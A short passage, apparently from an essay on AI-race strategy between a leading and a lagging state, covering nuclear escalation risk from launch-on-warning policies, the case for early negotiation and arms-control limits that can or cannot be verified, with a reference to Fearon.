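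The laggard's efforts to protect itself can also endanger the leader. In the earlier numerical example, the prize is worth 1 in each period and nuclear retaliation is a loss of 1,000 for the leader. If fear of the leader drives the laggard to adopt a launch-on-warning policy or automate its forces, and this adds a 0.1 per cent chance per period of a mistaken nuclear attack, the leader's expected loss is 1 per period, as much as the whole prize is worth. The leader would therefore benefit from restraint even if it meant giving up nearly all of the prize, but only if restraint persuaded the laggard to drop these measures.

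A lead that will soon end also gives the leader a reason to negotiate early. While ahead, the leader can offer restraint that the laggard values highly, and ask for rules that will protect it once the laggard catches up. Both sides may also want to keep AI from helping individuals or small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Fearon compares this to the shared U.S. and Soviet interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, although AI would be much harder to monitor.

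The leader could accept narrower limits without giving up its general lead in AI. For example, it could promise not to put thousands of missile interceptors into orbit, and the laggard could see for itself whether the leader kept that promise. A promise not to use AI to search for submarines would be much harder to check, because the leader could break it with software and sensors it already had.
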